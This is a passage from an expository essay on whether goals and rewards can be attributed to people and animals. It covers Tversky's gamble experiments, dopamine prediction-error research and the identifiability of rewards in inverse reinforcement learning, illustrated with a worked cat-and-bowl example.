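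Abel and colleagues give another example in which an agent on a grid can choose any direction but must always move in that same direction. To see whether such tasks are rare, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The proportion that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

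A reward can express the man's wish if the description of his situation at dinner includes what he had for lunch. He could get a reward of 1 for a dish he hasn't yet eaten that day. The proof therefore leaves open that a person who likes variety has a reward, but it shows that a researcher who leaves out something the person remembers may look for a reward that can't exist, even though the person's wishes are sensible.

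Using more than one reward also helps. In the meal example, one reward could count pasta dishes and another curry dishes, and a day would be acceptable if both counts reached one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies (those that involve no chance). But using several rewards gives up the single total that a measure like Legg and Hutter's needs.

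Wishes about what one would do in a hypothetical situation cause a different problem. A woman may want to be the kind of person who would return a lost wallet, even if she never finds one. In that case, two policies that differ only in what she would do with a wallet lead to the same life, so any reward she collects is the same for both. Abel and colleagues also describe such tasks. Bowling and colleagues exclude them by assuming that goals concern only what actually happens, which simplifies their theorem but leaves out part of what many people mean by good character.

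### Choices that go in circles

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tested transitivity with five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in equal steps as the prize fell.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky thought that some people would choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the one with the better chance when the difference was large. Someone who ignores differences of up to 2/24 will choose a over b and b over d, because a has a bigger prize than b, and b has a bigger prize than d. But the chances of winning a and d differ by 3/24, so this person will choose d over a. No set of rewards for the gambles can reproduce these choices, because a would need a higher reward than b, b than d, and d than a.

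After a first session with eighteen students, Tversky kept the eight whose choices suggested that their preferences might be circular. Each then compared all ten possible pairs of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky took a student to prefer whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By this test, five of the eight had significantly intransitive preferences.

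The result became famous, but it has two weaknesses. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in Tversky's statistics, and when they corrected it, only one of the eight students failed the test. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky had also used the wrong test.

In one hypothetical example, a doctoral student, Jim, lets his adviser choose where they meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. Her ranking is transitive on any one day, but her choices form a cycle and look irrational when Jim combines the days.

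Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. For any three options, such a mixture has to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. He fails with a total of 1.1, although his choices would have passed Tversky's test. Someone who ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time must do both at least 80% of the time, so a transitive person would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

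When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, only one clearly failed. They also ran a new experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected, using two sets of gambles with cash prizes and a third with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student failed on both cash sets and nobody failed on the third, which is no more failures than chance would produce. *Risky decision making* also reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern did not find it.

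Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reopened the question by comparing models directly instead of asking only whether the data were compatible with transitivity. In one of their models, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, which can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four later ones that used the same type of gambles. In the three experiments that didn't preselect people for intransitivity, the best-supported model for 19 of the 77 participants failed both Tversky's test and the stricter one. None of the 19 came from Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment, so the proportion seems to vary a lot between groups.

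So most people probably have a consistent ranking of simple gambles at any given moment, though a substantial minority may not. But the ranking can change from moment to moment, which also makes it hard to find a single reward. Once we know where Jim's adviser teaches, a single reward, a short walk, explains all her choices. Nobody has found a similar fact that explains why a student's ranking of five gambles changes within an afternoon.

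People's choices fit independence less well than they fit transitivity. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979 that 82% of people preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In a second question, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second question only removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, so independence requires anyone who chose the certain 2,400 in the first to choose the 34% chance of 2,400 in the second. The choices were hypothetical, but economists have found similar patterns with real money. These tests follow an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

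Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so people could have goals that meet all the conditions and still choose badly. This is reasonable, and Kahneman and his colleagues concluded the same about the students with their hands in cold water. But the theorem assumes that people's goals are consistent, so it can't be evidence that they are. Another possible explanation of the 1979 answers is that missing out on a certain prize hurts more than missing out on an uncertain one. Winning nothing would then be a different outcome in each case, and independence would hold. If we can redescribe the outcomes whenever a condition fails, though, no choice can violate the conditions, and the claim that people have a single reward becomes as empty as the claim that people want whatever they choose.

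### Deciding what to want

Most people don't care whether they can run 42 kilometres. A man who signs up for a marathon begins to care, and training runs he would once have found a nuisance become satisfying. He picked the goal first and progress towards it then became rewarding, which is the reverse of the order in the reward hypothesis.

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield developed this view in 2019. They asked where the reward in reinforcement-learning models of animals comes from, since natural environments don't provide a score. They extended the homeostatic idea of reward from blood sugar to things like exam grades, whose set points a person can change.

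Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that a goal determines the reward and also affects which features of the world people notice and which actions they consider. In an earlier experiment, Samuel McDougle, Collins and colleagues showed people pairs of unfamiliar abstract images and told them which one to treat as the target. People learned to make the choices that led to the target images, much as they learned to make choices that earned points. This shows that people can quickly adopt a reward they are given, but not how they choose one for themselves.

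Guy Davidson and colleagues, in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), studied goals that people make up. They asked people to invent games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, then translated each game into a short computer program that scores the play. One program might give a point for every ball that lands in the bin after bouncing off a wall. They also built a model that generates new games in the same format. In this approach, a goal is a program that produces rewards, and a person can make up a new goal in a few minutes.

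Someone who believes in a single reward can answer that there must be a reason the man chose the marathon over the piano. Perhaps he expected pride or better health, and the real reward is whatever he was after. This may be right, but nobody has been able to say what that reward is, and a friend's suggestion or a poster may have influenced his choice as much as any calculation did.

Self-chosen goals are also a problem for measuring intelligence. If we score people by how well they achieve the goals they set themselves, a man who decides to do nothing all day and does so gets a perfect score. Pierre's stone, whose reward is its own age, would score well for the same reason. A fair score would have to give more credit for harder goals or judge how well people choose their goals. Judging their choices would require some standard other than the goals themselves.

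### A calculation in the brain

Even if people's choices and goals shift, they could all develop from a fixed reward signal in the brain. The best-known candidate involves dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release to influence other neurons. In the 1980s and 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded these dopamine neurons in monkeys. They fired when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If no juice followed the light, they fired less than usual.

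In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this is how an error signal behaves in a reinforcement-learning program. The program keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come, and at each moment it calculates

prediction error = reward received + new V − old V.

(This leaves out the discount factor.) A positive error means things are going better than the program predicted. The program then adjusts the earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, say one half.

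Suppose a monkey sees a light it can't predict and then gets juice worth 1. To begin with, it expects nothing from the light.

| Trial and event | Reward | New V | Old V | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, light | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, juice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The error of 1 on the first trial raises the estimate for the light from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial, half of the response has therefore moved from the juice to the light, and the estimate rises to 0.75. If the experimenter withheld the juice on a third trial, the error would be −0.75, which matches the drop in firing that Schultz saw.

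The calculation explains how a light can become exciting, but we assumed that the juice is worth 1. That number is the *primary reward*, from which the monkey learns all the others. The table would look the same whether it stood for sweetness, relief from thirst or the act of swallowing.

Recordings can help to find the primary reward when an outcome is completely unexpected and leads to nothing further. The prediction error then equals the reward, as it does for the juice on the first trial. But suppose a woman unexpectedly finds a $10 note and her dopamine neurons respond with an error of 1. The response would be the same whether the note had a primary reward of 1, or a primary reward of 0 and a learned value of 1 because of what it will buy. Almost everything an adult cares about has some learned value, so this problem is much worse for people than for a monkey drinking juice.

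### Wanting and liking

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University let rats press a lever that sent a brief electric current into their own brains. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, rats had an hour a day to choose between food and stimulation, and some chose stimulation so often that they starved.

The rats may have pressed the lever frantically because the current was an enormous reward in itself, with no need for food or sex, or because it repeatedly made their brains register that things had gone better than expected. The prediction-error theory suggests the second explanation. Suppose the current has no reward but adds an error of 1 every time, however much the rat already expects. With the same adjustment of one half, the estimate for pressing the lever goes up by 0.5 with every press and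 never levels off, so it eventually exceeds the estimate for every other action.

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, distinguished two things that most people would call reward. *Liking* is the pleasure of having something, and *wanting* is the motivation to get it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, which gives researchers a sign of liking that doesn't depend on what the animal works for. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues reported that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine would not eat on their own, but still licked their lips when researchers put sugar into their mouths. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine worked harder for sweet food without appearing to like it more.

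In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge showed that wanting can change before the animal has any chance to learn. Rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they backed away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting. A value stored from past experience would still have kept them away, so their brains must have worked out a new value from the state of their bodies.

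If how much a person wants something can differ from how much they like it, a scorer has to decide which to treat as the reward. A man with an addiction may want a drug more every year and like it less. Neuroscientists can measure both, but the measurements don't establish which is his goal.

### A common currency

Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that the brain converts different goods, such as an apple and $2, into a common currency to compare them. They pooled brain-scanning studies and found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was more active when people considered things they valued more, whatever kind of thing it was. In an experiment published in 2011, they scanned hungry and thirsty people choosing between risky options. Some regions mainly tracked the value of food and others the value of money, but the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked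 both on the same scale.

This is the best evidence that anything in the brain resembles a single number. But that number would be the value a person puts on an option when choosing, which is a forecast that already includes what they have learned. Even if a person values every option on one scale, those values don't identify the underlying reward.

In a 2021 paper, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that brains may not store economic values at all. People pay more attention to things they value, get more excited about them and prepare to reach for them, so a brain region that tracks any of these will also appear to track value. An animal also doesn't need values to choose. It can learn directly what to do, for example by becoming a little more inclined to turn left each time turning left goes well. Over many turns, it can develop a strong tendency to go left without storing how much going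 left is worth.

Hayden and Niv's argument is a serious problem for researchers who hope to read a person's values from a brain scan, but it doesn't rule out reward. A person or animal that learns without stored values for its options still needs a signal that things went well, so it may well have a primary reward.

### The dispute about dopamine

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the prediction-error theory. In one experiment, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. Under that theory, a mouse should gradually learn that sugar comes often in this box, so each drop should become less surprising and the dopamine response should shrink. But the response grew. Jeong and colleagues proposed that when something important happens, the brain looks back for what came before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth finding.

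Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment on mice that had learned that a smell predicted a reward. When extra rewards arrived without warning between trials, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the smell. When a second smell announced the extra rewards, neither response fell. Jeong and colleagues' model works backwards from rewards to what came before them. The original smell comes before the same share of rewards in both cases, so the model predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues could explain the difference with prediction errors, as long as their own model included what a mouse expects while it waits between trials.

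Namboodiri's group has also reported that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn. A model that learns a fixed fraction of the error on each trial doesn't predict this. Researchers may be able to repair the prediction-error theory again, but each repair depends on assumptions about how the mouse divides up time, and these are hard to check separately.

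Other work from 2025 suggests that dopamine has several functions. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the mouse brain reflected how unusual an action was for the animal, not how rewarding it was. This signal could build habits by strengthening whatever the animal does often. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that different dopamine neurons respond to different sizes and delays of reward, so together they represent a range of possible rewards rather than one average. If both findings are right, nobody could identify an animal's reward by measuring its total dopamine.

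Both sides of the dispute rely on a list of primary rewards that the researcher supplies. The table with the monkey's juice needs one, and so does Jeong and colleagues' model, which has to start from some events that matter to the animal from birth, such as the taste of sugar, before it can compute what causes them. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what brain research could contribute to safer AI, still treat working out the brain's reward functions as a future project. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, as one method.

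## Can a reward be worked out from behaviour?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a record of what somebody did and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in 2000. They developed them partly because reinforcement learning might be a good model of how people and animals learn, and such a model is incomplete without a reward.

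Nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without assuming something about how well the subject pursues it. For now, we assume we know whether the subject always picks the best action and, if it doesn't, exactly how its choices differ. We also assume that it has correct beliefs about what its actions do.

### Revealed preference

The idea came first from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she prefers the one she bought. Suppose apples and pears cost $1 each, and Anna spends $6 on four apples and two pears. She could have bought two apples and four pears for the same money, so she seems to prefer the basket she chose. A month later pears cost $2, and she spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Her old basket would have cost only $8, so now she seems to prefer the new one, and no fixed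 ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

This approach became known as revealed preference theory, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem back to engineering, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether you can watch a control system work and recover the cost function it minimises.

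Anna gets her apples as soon as she pays for them. Many choices have later consequences, which makes the choices harder to interpret. A cat that walks to the kitchen may enjoy the walk, or it may dislike walking but want the food in the bowl.

### The reward that fits everything

Ng and Russell assumed that the subject always picks the best action in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates the condition that a reward must meet if it depends only on the state. In every state, the subject's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

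A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition. Every state is then worth zero and no action is better than any other, so whatever the subject did was optimal. A reward of 7 everywhere also meets it. An algorithm that only looks for a reward that fits the behaviour can therefore correctly return one under which the subject has no preferences.

To get a more useful answer, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the chosen action better than the next best by as wide a margin as possible, and rewards that are zero in most states. The user sets the weight on the preference for zeros, and if it is too large, the all-zero reward is again the answer. The user also has to cap the size of the reward, because multiplying it by a thousand would otherwise make every margin a thousand times wider.

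Zhu and colleagues tried to work out a reward from behaviour on a simulated 16-by-16 grid, where one move in ten went in a random direction. They gave the algorithm the complete optimal policy. The pattern of rewards it recovered had a similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and an unrelated pattern scores about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the original policy in 94% of squares.

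This is a good result for a flawless agent with one fixed reward. But Zhu and colleagues warn that the method is likely to return the all-zero reward if a subject pursues several conflicting subgoals in turn. They address this by cutting the record into one piece per subgoal and fitting a reward to each. In their example, they told the algorithm where to cut. A researcher watching someone whose goals shift during an afternoon would also have to work out where to cut.

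### Allowing for noise

If a cat goes to its bowl on most evenings but not all, it isn't always picking the best action, unless the alternatives are exactly as good. Most researchers therefore assume *softmax choice*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value multiplied by a number called the *precision*. At zero precision the subject picks at random, and at high precision it nearly always picks the best action.

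Machine-learning researchers arrived at softmax through the *maximum-entropy* method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and tried on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by its features, such as the length of motorway. Many policies would produce the same average features as the real drivers, and the method selects the most random of them to avoid adding habits the data don't support. The result is a softmax policy for a reward that gives each feature a weight. The algorithm starts with initial weights, computes how a driver with those weights would behave, compares that driver's average features with those of the real drivers, and adjusts the weights until the averages match.

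The method can handle very large datasets. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for Google Maps that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. As far as they know, it is the largest published application.

Rust had reached the same formula from economics two decades before Ziebart. In 1987 he modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust's model belongs to a family called *dynamic discrete choice*. In it, Zurcher always picks the best option, but each option has a small extra payoff that changes every month and that Zurcher can see but the economist can't. If these hidden payoffs follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, Zurcher's choices look like softmax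 to the economist.

Rawat and Rust call the two approaches nearly equivalent because they produce the same choice probabilities and equations for value. But economists attribute the noise in choices to circumstances they can't observe, while the maximum-entropy approach treats the subject as if it liked to mix its actions. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about randomness for its own sake.

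### What one environment leaves open

If a subject chooses by softmax and favours some actions over others, its reward can't be zero everywhere, because a subject with zero reward would pick every action equally often. Many different rewards would still produce the same behaviour, and the full set of them can be described mathematically.

Set the precision to 1. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, and let γ be the discount factor. The value of an action is its immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the probability π of taking an action equals the action's value minus V(s):

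log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) − V(s).

Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · expected V(s′).

A researcher can estimate π by counting how often the subject takes each action, and can learn where each action leads by watching. But nobody observes V. Cao and colleagues proved that we can choose any number as the value of each state and calculate r from the formula. An agent with that reward will behave exactly as the subject did, and its values will be the numbers we chose.

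Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent values. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Changing V is a form of *reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999 as a way to give a learning machine hints without changing what it ends up doing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more data can't remove the ambiguity, because two rewards related in this way produce exactly the same data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions, and notes that behaviour also gives no information about the reward in situations the subject never encounters.

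Real records are finite, so a policy estimated from them will contain errors, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these errors carry over into the estimated reward. The logarithm makes this worse for rare actions. It takes a very long record to tell whether a cat does something once in 1,000 times or once in 10,000, but the two rates imply rewards that differ by 2.3. In the example that follows, that is more than the difference in reward between the cat's favourite action and the alternative.

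### A cat, a bowl and a sofa

A cat moves between a bowl in the kitchen and a sofa in the living room, through a door that it can push open. At the bowl, it stays with probability 0.8 and goes to the sofa with probability 0.2. On the sofa, it goes to the bowl with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9.

If V is zero for both places, each reward is the logarithm of a probability. If V is instead 10 for the bowl and 0 for the sofa, the reward for staying at the bowl is −0.22 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.78, and the reward for leaving is −1.61 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 8.39.

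| Action | Probability | Reward if V is zero everywhere | Reward if V(bowl) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the bowl, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| At the bowl, leave | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| On the sofa, go to the bowl | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| On the sofa, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Only the differences between rewards affect the cat's choices, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what it chooses. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that the cat is suffering. With the first set, the cat mildly prefers staying at the bowl to leaving it. With the second, it loves leaving the bowl and hates walking back. It usually stays because it can save the pleasure of leaving for later, and once it leaves, it can't do so again without the walk back, which it hates. A cat with either set would behave identically in this house, so no amount of watching it there would tell us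 which set it has.

Now the door jams while the cat is in the kitchen. Staying and pushing at the door both leave the cat at the bowl, so the two actions differ only in their immediate reward. Once the cat has learned that the door won't open, the first reward predicts that it will still stay 80% of the time. The second predicts that it will push at the door 99.95% of the time, because the immediate reward is higher for pushing than for staying.

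It seems odd to assign the 8.39 to pushing when the cat may have wanted to reach the sofa. If the reward instead depends on where the cat actually ends up, a push at the jammed door has a reward of −1.61 + 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −0.61. This is 1.39 less than staying, so the second reward also predicts 80%. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. But as long as the door worked, pushing it and reaching the sofa always went together, so the cat's behaviour doesn't show which of them it enjoyed.

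### Which ambiguities change an intelligence score

As long as the door works, both rewards rank policies in the same order. Here is the total discounted reward of three policies that start at the bowl.

| Policy | Total if V is zero everywhere | Total if V(bowl) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the cat's more common action | −2.2 | 7.8 |
| Behave like the cat | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| Toss a coin each time | −9.2 | 0.8 |

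Every total in the last column is 10 higher than the total beside it, because shaping adds the V of the starting state to every policy's total. The ranking of the policies and the gaps between their totals therefore stay the same. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) use this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They treat the logarithm of the observed policy as the reward, as in our first column, and show that this is enough to find the difference in value between any two policies, although it doesn't identify the true reward.

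We could therefore give the cat a score in its own house without settling what it wants. Let 0% be the total from tossing a coin and 100% the best total possible. The cat scores 60% with either reward. (This counts every trip to the sofa as a slip. In Rust's model, the cat would have had a hidden reason for each trip and would have chosen perfectly.)

The two rewards can give different scores when the environment changes. Suppose the cat still stays 80% of the time after the door jams. It still scores 60% with the first reward, but it scores −60% with the second, because it misses most of its chances to push. A measure like Legg and Hutter's adds up results from many environments, so a reward that researchers fitted in only one of them could make the same cat look intelligent or unintelligent.

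The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. If we double every reward and halve the precision, the cat behaves in exactly the same way. Van der Laan and colleagues note that we can't separate the two from behaviour, and they follow the usual practice of setting the precision to 1. This can't change the ranking of policies for a single cat, but it matters when we compare two cats by their totals, because we don't know whether one cat's unit of reward is worth more than the other's. The same problem arises if we try to add up how much Ada and Ben each care about money and children.

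Percentages avoid this problem because the unit cancels out. But they give equal weight to an environment where the cat can gain almost nothing and one where it might starve. Anyone who wants to give the second environment more weight needs to know the scale, at least for comparing situations.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

A researcher with data from only one environment can get a single answer by making an assumption about V or the reward. Rust's model of the bus engines, for example, sets the reward of one of the two actions to zero, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains. This assumption is reasonable if the subject has an option, such as walking away, that plausibly gives no reward.

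Another common assumption is that reward depends only on where the subject is, so the cat must get the same reward for staying at the bowl as for leaving it. The formula then makes V higher at the bowl than on the sofa by 1.39/0.9, or 1.54, and the reward for each moment higher by the same amount. This cat simply likes being at the bowl. With the door jammed, it has no reason to prefer either action, so it should push half the time.

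| Assumption | Reward for staying at the bowl minus reward for leaving | How often the cat stays when the door jams |
|---|---|---|
| The two places have the same V | 1.39 | 80% |
| The bowl's V is 10 higher | −7.61 | 0.05% |
| Reward depends only on where the cat is | 0 | 50% |
| Moving between the two places pays nothing | 0.73 | 67% |

All four assumptions fit the cat's normal behaviour perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for any of them. Rawat and Rust say that fixing the reward of one action in each state is risky, because a wrong choice can fit behaviour in the old environment exactly and still produce wrong predictions about a new one.

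The right assumption can be very useful, though. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. An existing method had learned something like a reward, but it was tied to how the ant's body had worked during training, so the ant failed completely. Fu and colleagues' method separates the reward from the V of each state, and the ant learned to crawl using that reward. They could prove that this separation works only if each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. A cat that enjoys scratching at doors would violate the second condition, because its reward depends on the action.

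### Watching in a second environment

Jamming the door can replace an assumption as well as test one. Suppose the cat stays 67% of the time once it knows the door won't open. The odds of staying are then about 2 to 1, and their logarithm, 0.73, is the difference between the immediate rewards for staying and leaving. When the door works, the same difference equals 1.39 − 0.9 × (V(bowl) − V(sofa)), so V(bowl) is 0.73 higher than V(sofa). This determines all four rewards, apart from a constant that we could add to each.

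Cao and colleagues proved this in general. If two subjects have the same reward and their environments are different enough, their behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned "different enough" into a condition that a researcher can check. Each pair of a state and an action gives one equation, because the reward calculated from the first environment must equal the reward calculated from the second. The unknowns are V for every state in each environment. The reward is identifiable if and only if the equations determine these unknowns up to one overall constant. In the cat example, three of the four equations are independent, which is just enough to determine the four unknowns up to that constant.

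Rolland and colleagues then tested the condition on simulated agents. It held in all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares when the two environments differed only in how often a move failed to go as intended, and they recovered the true reward there, apart from the constant.

But the condition assumes that we know the policies exactly. Suppose the door only sticks, failing to open on one push in twenty. A cat that just likes being at the bowl will now stay there 79.1% of the time, while a cat whose two places have the same V will stay 80% of the time, as before. We could in principle use the sticking door to work out which of these two rewards the cat has, but we would have to record several thousand decisions to see the difference. With the jammed door, the two figures are 50% and 80%, so a few dozen decisions would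 be enough.

The two subjects can instead differ in patience. A kitten with the same reward as the cat but a discount factor of zero would ignore the future, so its choices in the working house would reveal the immediate rewards, just as the jammed door does. Rolland and colleagues showed that two known discount factors are often enough, even in a single environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that in many applications, behaviour can identify unknown discount factors along with the reward. One of its examples is doctors who differ in how aggressively they wean patients.

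This works only if the subjects have the same reward. That may be a fair assumption for doctors treating the same illness, but a kitten and an adult cat may want different things, and so may a woman at 20 and at 60. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one subject in an environment that changes over time. This is better, but it requires the subject's goals to stay the same while its surroundings change, and people's goals often change too. A woman who moves to a city with no mountains may take up swimming because she can't climb there or because she now prefers swimming.

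### Rewards that no experiment can find

Some parts of a reward can't be worked out from behaviour, however many environments we use. Suppose our cat gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day, whatever it does. The cat can't influence the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every policy and never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that when something in the environment changes by itself, as the weather does, the reward can't be identified no matter how many subjects we observe.

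This doesn't matter for ranking policies. Rolland and colleagues showed this with a grid on which the wind blew the agent about. They could never identify the reward, but after watching agents under four patterns of wind, they could calculate the best policy for patterns they hadn't seen. Their general rule is that a fitted reward is safe to use in a new environment if watching the subject there would add no information about the reward. But a scorer who compared raw totals would need to account for the reward from sunshine, because otherwise a cat in Seville would score higher than an equally capable cat in Bergen.

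We can often rule out hidden parts like this by restricting what the reward may depend on. Rolland and colleagues' other example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by chance. With 400 states and two environments, the equations had to determine 799 quantities but determined only 552. The researchers then assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its existing capital and its new investment. With only three weights to find, they could identify the reward exactly.

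A similar assumption would make Ada's case much easier. If her reward is a weighted sum of money, mood and children, we might be able to infer from her choices how much money she would give up for a child. But the estimate depends on what we include in the sum. If she also cares about her reputation and we leave it out, we will interpret what she does for her reputation as something she does for money.

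### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can choose which environments to watch a subject in can infer its reward from far fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of choosing them for simulated agents. The method first cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in the other environments. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to find an equally good reward.

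The choice of environment matters because some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two environments where a reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first. Identifying a reward is even harder when there are other players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that it can be impossible to identify the exact reward from watching one fixed pair of strategies, and instead aims for a reward that would lead a player to respond in roughly the same way.

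Villin and colleagues assume that they know the subject's precision and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the subject departs from their model, the error grows in proportion to how far its behaviour falls short of the best. An experimenter can build as many mazes for a rat as the method requires, but nobody can rearrange a person's life like that. Researchers who study people usually have to wait for a change in the law or find an experiment someone else has run.

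One such experiment took place in Mexico, where a government programme paid poor families in randomly chosen villages to keep their children in school. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a dynamic discrete choice model to families in the villages that got no payments, and used it to predict the effect of the payments. This was possible because children who go to school give up wages, and wages varied between families, so a payment for attending school should work much like a fall in what a child could earn. Rawat and Rust cite the study as a case where the model accurately predicted how the paid families would respond. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the data used to fit the model included no families who were paid. But the payments changed only the cost of schooling, so the experiment couldn't test any part of the parents' reward that doesn't affect whether they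 send their children to school.

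## Can what someone wants be separated from how well they pursue it?

Everything we inferred about the cat's reward depended on assuming that it chose by softmax. But that is an assumption about how competently the cat pursues its reward, and competence is what a measure of intelligence is supposed to find out. Any score based on own reward therefore seems to involve a circle:

1. To score people by how well they achieve their own goals, we need to know their reward.
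2. To infer their reward from their behaviour, we need to assume something about how competently they pursue it.
3. Their competence is what we wanted the score to measure.

If this argument is right, the score only reflects the assumption we started with. We can hardly deny that the score depends on the reward, since the player who kept guessing "none" in the coin game looked either foolish or perfect depending on whether she wanted the dollar. Critics of the argument therefore try to show that a weak assumption about competence is enough, or that we can learn the reward in some other way.

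### Tea on six days out of ten

Tom gets a free hot drink at work every day, and he picks tea over coffee on 60% of days. If he chooses by softmax, the logarithm of his odds of picking tea equals his precision multiplied by the difference in reward between the two drinks:

precision × (reward of tea − reward of coffee) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405.

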